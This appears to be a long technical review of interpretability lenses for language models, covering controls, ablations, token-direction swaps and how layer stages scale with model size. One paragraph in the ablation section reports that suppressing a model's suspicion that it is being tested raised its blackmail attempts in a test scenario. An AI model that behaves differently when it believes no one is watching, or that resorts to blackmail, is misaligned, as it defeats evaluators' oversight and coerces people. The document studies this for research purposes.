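A readable list of tokens shows that those words can be recovered from a hidden state, but later layers may not use them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages that the text never named. When the passage was in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readings whatever the task. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared about equally often in every task,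 so the readings alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the objects' positions changed the answer, although a probe could recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count at those positions, but replacing the states no longer changed the answer.

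### Controls that need no intervention

The easiest control is to run the lens on a few dozen unrelated prompts and count the distinct top tokens. This check revealed the filler-token artefact on GPT-2.

The next is to compare each token's probability with its usual one:

$$s_l(v) = \log_2 \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Here $p_l(v)$ is the probability the lens gives token $v$ in this reading, and $q_l(v)$ is its average at the same layer over a large sample of ordinary text. If "the" has 5% in this reading and 5% on average, it scores 0. If "spider" has 1% in this reading and 0.001% on average, it scores about 10 bits, even though it ranks below "the".

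Subtracting the hidden state of a matched prompt before projecting also removes what the two prompts share, which is often common function words. This works only if the prompts match closely. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". Starting the second prompt with a lowercase "the" moved "food" down to rank 12 and put "sold" and "more" at the top. The two prompts should share their opening words, the current token and the predicted next token, and they should first differ several tokens into the text.

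Claims about how long a word stays in the lens's readings need a comparison with shuffled positions, because a lens that output commas everywhere would otherwise look very persistent. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the lens's top token at one position was still on top a few positions later, then repeated the measurement with the positions in random order. The real order showed hardly more persistence than the shuffled order in the early layers, but much more in the middle layers.

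One can use random vectors to check whether a reader is finding meaning in noise, since even a random vector produces a top-ten list. The test is to mix these lists with the real ones and ask someone who doesn't know which are which to pick those that fit the prompt.

Rewording the prompt tests whether a reading depends on the prompt's meaning or its wording. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models encode the direction of cause and effect, sets a good standard. A hidden state counts as encoding the answer only if a fixed linear readout recovers it, the same readout gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the prompt makes the opposite true, and a random direction and a sham readout both stay at chance.

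A word can also appear just because the prompt mentions it. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, it often appeared in the Jacobian lens. It almost never appeared without an instruction, but it sometimes appeared when models were told to ignore it. Just mentioning it could make it appear almost as strongly as telling models to focus on it. The right baseline is therefore a prompt that mentions the word without giving the model a reason to use it.

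Fitted lenses also need to be tested by refitting them on different text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text can turn identical hidden states into tokens in different languages. Anyone who uses a fitted lens to claim that a model "thinks in English" should run this test first.

#### Comparing with a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these comparisons into a hypothesis test. The procedure is to choose a score $T$ for the finding, such as the share of prompts on which the expected word reaches the top ten, and to compute it again on $B$ randomised versions of the model or data. A standard estimate of the p-value is then

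$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_b$ is the score of randomised version $b$. With 99 versions, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

Random weights, randomly rotated hidden states and shuffled labels can all serve as null models, but they test different things. Rotating the hidden states destroys their alignment with the unembedding matrix, so almost any working lens will beat this null. Shuffling the labels means scoring each reading against another prompt's expected word. This is a stricter test, because a lens that lists the same plausible words for every prompt will fail it. It also takes almost no extra computation once the readings exist.

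### Ablation

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the lens finds. That takes an intervention, and the simplest is ablation, which removes one direction from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a test that removes a token's lens direction from the hidden state and runs the remaining layers on the result. If the output doesn't change, the model may not need that direction, or it may have another copy of the information.

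*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides a clear example because its task, processing nested brackets, has a known correct procedure. Three quantities could be read from the models' hidden states: the nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when attention to the most recent open bracket was blocked.

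Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at each position over a band of layers. They left alone any token among the ten most likely in the unedited output, because removing a word that the model is about to say will obviously change its output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while scores for classifying sentiment and for multiple-choice MMLU questions hardly changed. General damage to the model would have lowered all of these scores.

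The other necessary comparison is a random edit of the same size. In a test where Claude models described their own stream of consciousness, removing the ten strongest directions sharply reduced their use of experiential language, while random edits of the same size left it near its usual level.

Removing the 28 tokens that express suspicion of a test scenario reduced the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180. This is good evidence that the suspicion had some effect on behaviour, but the edited runs were compared with unedited ones. Removing 28 unrelated tokens of similar strength would show how much of the change comes from the size of the edit.

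### Patching a state from another prompt

Activation patching, which Rana used on forbidden words, copies a whole hidden state rather than just one direction. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" from their Eiffel Tower prompt into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The patch shows that this state was enough to produce the new answer, but not that the readable part was responsible, because the whole vector moved, including everything the lens doesn't display. Patching is therefore a way to test the role of a layer and position, but a poor way to test the role of a particular word. Its results also mean little at the last layer, as in Rana's experiment.

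*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies models that predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a linear probe fitted the ideal estimate of the hidden state well, but even replacing the full residual state did not steer the model's output. The same kind of patch worked in the study's main experiment.

A stronger design also tries to undo the effect. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), the researchers transplanted internal content from one run to another in models that answer questions about small generated worlds. For one model, this changed 392 of 512 answers. Putting back a single set of the receiving run's own vectors restored the original answer in all 512 cases, and installing only the changed version of those vectors reproduced the transplant's result in 508. Together, these results locate the effect much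 more precisely than the transplant alone. The researchers also generated new test cases and fixed the evaluation plan before the first run, so they could not choose favourable examples.

### Swapping one token direction for another

A swap tests a particular word by replacing it with another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. For a source word $s$ and a target word $t$ with lens directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, Gurnee and colleagues proceed as follows:

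1. Put the two directions side by side in a matrix, $V = [v_s\; v_t]$.
2. Read the two coordinates, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that together come closest to $h$.
3. Exchange the two numbers, which gives $\sigma(c)$.
4. Write them back: $h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$.
5. Let the remaining layers run on $h'$.

Suppose the vectors have three entries, with $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.6, 0.8, 5)$. The coordinates of $h$ along $v_s$ and $v_t$ are 3 and 1, because $3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8, 0)$. Exchanging them gives $h' = (2.8, 2.4, 5)$. The third entry stays at 5 because the third axis is at right angles to both directions. Using the inner products of $h$ with $v_s$ and $v_t$ as coordinates would have given 3.6 and 2.8, which counts the overlap between the two directions twice.

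On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the top answer from 8 to 6. This is better evidence than an ablation would be, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from outputting 8, but few would make it output 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, with the replacement word chosen at random from the same category, the swap made the matching answer the top one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

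The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", so the swap might only be inserting the answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model looks up the number of legs afterwards.

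#### Inside and outside the lens's span

A successful swap along a lens direction does not show whether another direction would have worked just as well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with vectors built without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the hidden state just before Sonnet 4.5's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then used sparse decomposition to split the result into a part made of 16 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

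The model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if it brought a different item, originally outside the top ten, into the top five outputs. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 90 two-step questions, using a similar vector for the unspoken step and counting a success only if the new answer came first:

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
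|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the lens's sparse span | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside it, with the relevant lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row tests whether later layers turn the outside part into lens directions and then use those directions. They apparently do, since holding the coordinates fixed removes most of the effect.

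So the small part inside the span is much better at changing the model's output. But the naming test scaled all the edits to the same length, whereas the outside part is naturally nearly four times as long as the inside part. The 5% figure therefore applies to edits of equal length, not to the proportions found in the model. An injection experiment partly addresses this concern, since the outside part rarely led the model to report the concept even at several times the strength.

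The figures don't show that the model ignores the other 93%, because both tests end in a one-word answer, the kind of output the lens was built around. In another experiment, the model continued text with a fixed line width and broke its lines at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. Using the lens directions to change every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break, so the model was tracking line length in a form that the lens missed.

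Failed swaps are ambiguous for the same reason. Swapping the argument in one-step prompts, such as "France" in "the capital of France is", succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the lens, particularly with number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may use different directions for them than the lens does.

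Other work gives more reasons not to assume that a model holds no information where the lens shows none. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) scores links between parts of a model that write information and parts that read it. When the writer was scored through the unembedding matrix and the reader in its own layer's coordinates, the correlation was −0.02, which would suggest no connection. When both were scored in the reader's coordinates, the correlation was 0.28, and the links beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) finds that information outside the output directions has limited influence on the answer. But in the one condition tested layer by layer, that influence was strongest in the middle of the model, so a test near the output would have underestimated it.

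The swap results come from Anthropic's closed models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model, as part of the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant, but cautions that analysis done after the fact is easy to overinterpret.

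### Choosing a layer for steering

Another test of a lens is whether it helps with a practical task. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards a chosen answer, and it works only at some layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether a lens can pick the right layer in Gemma-2-2B, a base model with 26 layers.

For five families of prompts, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic. The steering vector at each layer was the average hidden state on prompts with that answer minus the average on the others. Billa added it to the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose. Trying every layer gave the best one. The lens's choice was the layer at which its top token was most often the correct answer. The percentages give the rise at the chosen layer as a share of the best possible:

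| Family | Prompts with the target answer | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 3 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 74 | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 10 | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 4 | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 56 | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens identified the best or nearly the best layer for four of the five families, while the tuned lens did so for one. Billa attributes this to the fact that the model applies its own unembedding matrix to the steering vector, without the tuned lens's learned correction. If a layer is readable only with that correction, the steering vector there points in the wrong direction.

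The logit lens's four-to-one lead is less reliable than it looks. Three of its four wins come from families with ten or fewer target prompts, which is very few for estimating an average in 2,304 dimensions. In the two larger families, each lens won once. The comparison also leaves out the Jacobian lens, and it measures success by the next token's probability, which favours a lens that reads the output directions.

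Still, the experiment shows that being able to read a concept from a layer is weak evidence that the model uses it there. A trained probe classified the concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

### Late settling and wrong answers

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether a column that settles late is a sign that the model was unsure. They used the tuned lens on five models: two versions of Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The tests covered 11 multiple-choice datasets, and they treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones.

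The probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, so the timing of the jump contained hardly any information about correctness. The final probability contained a little, since it was somewhat lower for wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also computed the correlation between giving a wrong answer and settling late, for each model and dataset. They summarise the results as 97% positive and 80% below 0.300. The 85 values in their table are slightly stronger overall, with 81 positive (95%) and 58 below 0.300 (68%). Either way, the relationship is real but weak. A correlation of 0.300 accounts for 9% of the variation, and the largest in the table, 0.484, accounts for 23%.

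In an individual case, the settling layer is almost no help in deciding whether to trust the answer. A model can be confidently wrong, and the tuned lens shows when an answer becomes predictable, which may be before the model has computed it. Both problems apply equally to anyone who calls a model hesitant after looking at a single trajectory.

### A checklist for published figures

A figure without any intervention can still be useful if its text claims no more than it shows. *The Latin Substrate* treats its logit-lens readings as a sign of what is decodable and not as direct causal evidence. VISIT's flow graphs, which come with no causal tests, need the same label. A reviewer could ask:

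1. Does the caption name the model, the projection, the layers and positions shown, and the text used to fit the lens?
2. Does the last row reproduce the model's own output?
3. Does the lens give varied top tokens on unrelated prompts, and is the highlighted word more likely here than on average?
4. Does the reading survive rewording, and does it reverse when a small change to the prompt reverses the answer?
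5. Does the result beat random directions or shuffled labels under the same scoring rule?
6. How many prompts did the researchers try, and did they choose the words and layers before seeing the readings?
7. If the text says that the model uses a concept, is there an ablation, patch or swap, with a random edit of the same size for comparison?
8. Did the intervention produce the specific new answer that the explanation predicts, or did it only disrupt the old one?
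9. If the text says that a concept is absent, did a second projection and a patch also fail to find it?
10. If the text calls the model confident or unsure, does the measure separate right from wrong answers on a larger set of questions?

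## Whether layerwise structure persists as models grow

Using a picture of GPT-2 as a guide to an 80-layer model may involve three assumptions. The weakest is that readings from deeper layers are closer to the model's final prediction. A stronger one is that layers fall into the same stages in the same order, such as parsing the text, then working with concepts, then choosing a token. The strongest is that each stage keeps its relative depth, so that a change at layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small should appear near layer 40 of 80 in LLaMA-2-70B. Evidence for one assumption is not evidence for the next. For example, two models can go through the same stages in the same order but use very different shares of their layers for each.

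### Sharpening towards the output

Some sharpening is certain, because all three lenses reproduce the model's prediction at the last layer. The open questions are how early the readings start to approach that prediction and whether they do so steadily.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens usually ranks the model's final prediction near the top by the middle layers. In the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, this seems to happen later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the Jacobian lens's top tokens include the model's predicted next token. The share is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle ones and jumps in the last few.

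This contrast is not good evidence that large models form their predictions in later layers, because the two results come from different lenses, and the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. A comparison between model sizes has to use the same lens and texts for every model.

### Layer bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The same paper maps the stages of one large model in detail, numbering its layers on a scale from 0 to 100. The Jacobian lens shows little readable content before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92 it shows concepts that persist across neighbouring words, and after that the token the model is about to output. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace, after a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes share a small common store.

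Four statistics support these boundaries:

| Statistic | Before about 38% | From 38% to 92% | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Slow rise | Steep rise |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across positions | Near the shuffled level | High | Falls back towards the shuffled level |
| Dimensions that the token directions fill | Few | Most | A further, smaller rise |

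Excess kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. For token scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

The excess kurtosis of a bell curve is 0. If 32,000 token scores follow a bell curve except for ten that are ten standard deviations above the average, it rises to about 2.8. A value near 0 therefore suggests that the highest-scoring tokens are just the upper end of random variation.

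The last row of the table describes the lens itself, not any particular text. It gives the share of the hidden state's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens's token directions. In the early layers, these directions lie mostly in a small subspace. They spread across most of the available dimensions at the start of the middle band, and a little further near the output, where the lens's matrix approaches the identity.

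All four statistics depend on the Jacobian lens, so the empty early third may be an artifact of the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that an average derivative cannot detect so far from the output. The second explanation is plausible because the lens's directions nearly coincide there, which would make words hard to distinguish even if the information were present.

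### A test with blended inputs

To check the start of the band without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an input halfway between two words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of the vectors for countries $A$ and $B$:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and saved the hidden state at the country's position after every layer. They then measured how far each state lay along the line from the pure-$B$ state to the pure-$A$ state:

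$$s_l(\alpha) = \frac{\left(h_l(\alpha)-h_l(0)\right)\cdot\left(h_l(1)-h_l(0)\right)}{\|h_l(1)-h_l(0)\|^2}$$

An even blend gives about 0.5 if a layer carries the mixture forward, and close to 0 or 1 if the earlier layers have already resolved it into one country.

In the early layers, $s_l$ changed smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end of its range as $\alpha$ varied, then switched sharply to the other. This pattern is the best evidence that the boundary is a property of the model, because a poor lens could not have produced the pattern.

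The change is less abrupt than one might infer from the number 38. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much $\alpha$ had to increase to move $s_l$ from 10% to 90%, separately for the part of the state along the two countries' lens directions and the part outside the strongest lens directions. The required increase fell steeply for both parts between about layers 21 and 42, slightly earlier for the part along the lens directions. For the most ambiguous blends, this part favoured one country or the other in most trials by about halfway through the model, while the other part was still near 0.5 in many trials.

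The test also covers only country names, and no real text contains a blended input vector. The test shows that the processing of an ambiguous word changes in this region, but not that earlier layers lack readable concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues report another sign from the weights alone. At the start of the band, the output directions of feed-forward neurons interact unusually strongly with the next layer's attention weights, and this effect disappears shortly afterwards.

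### Haiku, Opus and open models

Most of these results come from Sonnet 4.5, but Gurnee and colleagues repeated some tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus models. Swaps along Jacobian lens directions changed the answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions at all three sizes. When they told the models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, that thing tended to reach the top of the lens's ranking more often in larger models.

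The earlier test on descriptions of experience removed the strongest lens directions between layers 38 and 54. In Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the text changed style but stayed coherent. In Haiku 4.5, it became incoherent before its style changed. The Opus results mildly support a similar band in those models, since the edit used the same relative depths. Haiku's band may lie elsewhere, or a smaller model may just tolerate large edits less well.

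These checks suggest that the lens finds usable directions at several model sizes, but they don't show where the band starts and ends. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the structure scales. A smaller model might have an equally rich workspace, a proportionally smaller one, a less reliable one or none.

Readings from open models give a rough idea of how much the starting point can vary. The table combines results from *MicroLens* and *JLence*, described earlier, with the set-up in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, which uses Qwen3.6-27B as its standard model:

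| Model | Layers | What the Jacobian lens reading refers to | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 34 | Unspoken US state enters the top five | 7 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | "Paris" ranks between 11th and 61st | 8–10 | 29–36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | "Paris" ranks first | 25 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | Layer treated as the start of the band | 24 | 38% |

The last row matches Sonnet 4.5 almost exactly, but the Sonnet 4.5 result may have guided the choice of layer. The other rows use different words and thresholds, so they can't show a trend with size. They do show that the lens can find a relevant word well before 38% of depth in a small model. The 38% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold across language models, and it isn't a good reason to skip the first third of a new model's grid.

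### The same order in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein compared layers without a lens, using the nearest-neighbour method described earlier, which compares layers by which texts they place close together. They applied it to 24 open models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The texts were 2,048 samples from a collection of web pages.

One example starts from an article about ice climbing. Seven of the article's ten nearest neighbours are the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, whereas two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. Layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model have no neighbours in common, but layer 30 shares six of ten with layer 40 of the Gemma model. So in this example, the two models are more similar at corresponding depths than the Llama model's own layers are at different depths.

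For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein made a table with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns, and filled in the average share of neighbours each pair of layers had in common. In every table, values were higher near the diagonal than elsewhere. Along the diagonal, they were about as high for middle layers as for early and late ones.

They tested this in two ways. A simple t-test gave p-values of at most $8 \times 10^{-7}$, but it treats all cells as independent, and neighbouring layers aren't. A stricter test, which shuffled the table in blocks of 5 × 5 cells to keep local similarity but destroy the diagonal, gave p-values of at most 0.00484. The shared order therefore holds up well across designs and sizes, at least on web text.

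It is less clear what the layers have in common. Many of the early neighbours in the climbing example ended with a request to follow someone on Twitter, so the agreement may come from a superficial feature that both models represent at that depth. The pattern also depends on the input. It is similar on film reviews but differs on some other kinds of text, and instruction prompts reveal late-layer differences between a base model and its tuned version. Similar neighbours are good evidence that two layers organise the same texts in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they perform the same step of a computation.

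### A fixed share of the layers or a fixed number

Wolfram and Schein report that the best-matching layers lie at roughly proportional depths in every pair of models. Their statistical test does not establish this, however, because it defines the diagonal loosely when two models differ in depth. For a model with $n$ layers and one with $m$, where $n \ge m$, layer $i$ of the deeper model counts as matching layer $j$ of the shallower one if

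$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, 48 more than Mistral-7B's 32. Layer 10 of Mistral-7B therefore counts as matching any Llama layer from 10 to 58, and 61% of the cells in the table lie on the "diagonal". Passing this test supports a shared order, but many different alignments could pass it.

The early layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B correspond almost one to one, while the long middle section of the larger model matches a much shorter section of the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein write that the one-to-one match generally covers the first 15 to 20 layers. The correspondence is therefore not proportional to depth, since layer 15 is 47% of the way through Mistral-7B but only 19% of the way through Llama-3.1-70B.

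The layers in the climbing example also aren't at strictly proportional depths. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is at 31% of the model's depth, while layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is at 48%. The later pair is much closer in relative depth, at 94% and 95%. These layers were only examples, and others may match even more closely, but they show that layers can match strongly without being at the same relative depth.

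A stage might occur at a fixed fraction of a model's depth or at a fixed layer number. These possibilities imply nearly the same location in models with similar numbers of layers, so only models of very different depth can distinguish them. In those comparisons, the early layers seem to follow the absolute layer number. Relative depth is still a reasonable first guess for where to look in a new model, but a higher percentage in one model than in another is not enough reason to call the stage "late" there.

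### What the extra layers do

Wolfram and Schein offer a possible explanation for the stretched middle. Every model has to parse its input, so parsing may take a similar number of layers whatever the model's size. The middle layers may do more abstract work that a small model compresses or leaves out. Wolfram and Schein connect this to earlier research on how layers divide the work, including *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) by Lad and colleagues, which describes early layers as parsing the text and resolving basic grammar, and later layers as finding the next token.

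Their measurements don't show whether the extra middle layers carry out new steps or spread the same steps over more layers. Either would make a long section of the large model resemble a short section of the small one. Interventions at particular layers are more informative.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 appeared in the Jacobian lens at successively later layers. To test the timing, they replaced each number in the hidden state with another, using average differences between prompts rather than lens directions. Replacing the 21 changed the answer when done around layer 71 of 100, replacing the 42 did so around layer 79, and replacing the 49 did so only in the last few layers.

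On this prompt, the last third of the model works through steps in sequence rather than only refining an existing answer. But this is one prompt in one model, and a smaller model might do the same three steps in fewer layers. To show that larger models use more steps, researchers would need to test longer calculations on models of several sizes and locate the intermediate results in each.

The layers within Sonnet 4.5's middle band also differ in function. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, then asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Across 63 prompts that the model had handled correctly before the edit, removing the direction for the implied country between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to output that country's name in both tasks. Removing it between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected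 the first task, but in the second it made the model output the forbidden name about five times as often. The same word in a grid can therefore help to suppress an answer at one depth and to produce it at another.

### English words or shared concepts

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues studied LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which makes the family well suited to testing whether a middle stage persists as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues cite the study for finding an English-like intermediate step when the models process non-English text, and they see something similar in Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with a Chinese answer, the lens shows "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the answer appears.

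An English word in the middle of the grid has two possible explanations. The model may be working in English and translating at the end, or it may be representing a concept that belongs to no particular language, which the lens shows as English because an English token is closest. Token projection alone can't distinguish the two, since it always outputs a token.

Some evidence from Claude favours concepts shared across languages. Gurnee and colleagues examined transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward part of the model with many simple units that each detect one direction and output another. One unit detects "water" in several languages together with common French words such as "avec", and outputs "eau". Similar units output the beginnings of the French words for "love" and "game". These units combine a concept with a target language, so they can work without translating from an English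 sentence. But three selected examples don't rule out an English bias elsewhere in the model.

The neighbour comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English texts and another model German translations, the layers still showed a faint diagonal, and agreement was highest in the middle. This method prints no tokens, so it has no built-in bias towards English. Agreement was lower than when both models received the same language, which suggests that the middle layers keep some information about the language of the text.

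### Image tokens in larger models

The results are less tidy for vision-language models, which cut an image into patches and convert each patch into a vector that the language model processes like a token. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested how readable these vectors are at each layer. They first ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored hidden states for the words in them. For each patch's vector, they then found the five most similar stored states and asked GPT-5 whether any of the matching words fitted the patch. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples.

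They applied this method to six existing models, and the average share of readable image tokens varied widely:

| Model | Readable image tokens |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35% |

In each of the three families, the larger model scores lower. Krojer and colleagues also note that trends across layers are less consistent in the larger models, and they leave the explanation to future work. A large model may therefore not repeat a small model's pattern over more layers.

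These figures are weak evidence that size itself reduces readability, because the two Qwen models come from different generations, as do the two LLaVA models, so their training and design differ too. Molmo-72B, the largest of the six models, has the second-highest score. The figures also cover only image tokens. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves, image tokens at the input were already most similar to text states from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, and changed little afterwards. Image tokens may therefore skip the early stages that words go through.

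Whether early layers appear empty also depends on the method. In the same self-trained models, fewer than 25% of image tokens were readable in the lower layers with the logit lens, with a steep rise later in most of them. When image tokens were compared with stored text states, 60–85% were readable at nearly every layer. This shows that a rising curve can come from a lens that suits late layers better. The higher figures don't prove that early layers use these concepts, because Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the models use what their method detects.

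### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* studies two of them. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 steps in total. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, runs two layers once, then a core of four layers 16 times, then two final layers once, for 68 steps in total.

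Ouro has four bands of concepts across its 192 steps, one in each loop, whereas it should have a single stretched band if stages depended only on relative depth. Each loop builds up readable concepts, turns them into something close to a token prediction and passes that to the next loop, which builds the concepts again. Huginn instead has a plateau of concepts through all 16 repetitions, followed by one step into the final layers. Both models have a stage of readable concepts, but its arrangement follows the loop structure and training rather than a fixed percentage of depth.

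Ouro also does not follow the pattern of readings sharpening steadily with depth. Under the logit lens, the divergence from the final prediction is about 2.5, 0.7 and 0.1 bits at the ends of the first three loops, but it is back up to about 1.2 bits one step before the end of the fourth. This is probably because Ouro's training requires a usable prediction only at the end of each loop.

The experiments also show that a lens can miss content that is present, which is a risk with ordinary models too. When the researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to Ouro's last step, it showed only punctuation through the first three loops. Lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. The first lens missed this content because the average derivative could not carry it across the loop boundaries. In a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, for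 example, "Italy" was present in the middle of both the second and third loops, but the fitted map from one to the other lost it.

Distance alone weakens the lens in a standard model as well. Across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the lens's top token matched the model's final choice only 2% of the time, although "Italy" still appeared in the readings. It is therefore worth testing the empty early third of Sonnet 4.5, or of any deep model, with a lens fitted to a nearer layer. However, that lens would show what an early layer passes on to a middle one rather than what it makes the model likely to say.

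Neither looped model isolates the effect of size. Both are small, they differ from each other in training and design, and the standard model used for comparison has at least seven times as many parameters. They show that more depth does not have to stretch out the same stages, but they provide little evidence about what happens when an ordinary model gets bigger.

### Comparisons that isolate size

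To isolate the effect of size, a comparison has to hold the model family, training data, prompts and lens fixed, and few of the available comparisons do. Katz and Belinkov's comparison of GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 XL comes close, because OpenAI trained both on the same data with the same design. Results for the two models looked similar, but the larger one has only 1.5 billion parameters. Chlenski and colleagues' layerwise comparison covered four sizes of Qwen 2.5, but it also included a Llama model and measured agreement between models rather than the position of a stage.

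Anthropic developed all the Claude models but has not published their sizes or training data. The 24 models Wolfram and Schein studied differ in nearly every way, which makes their shared order more impressive but also makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

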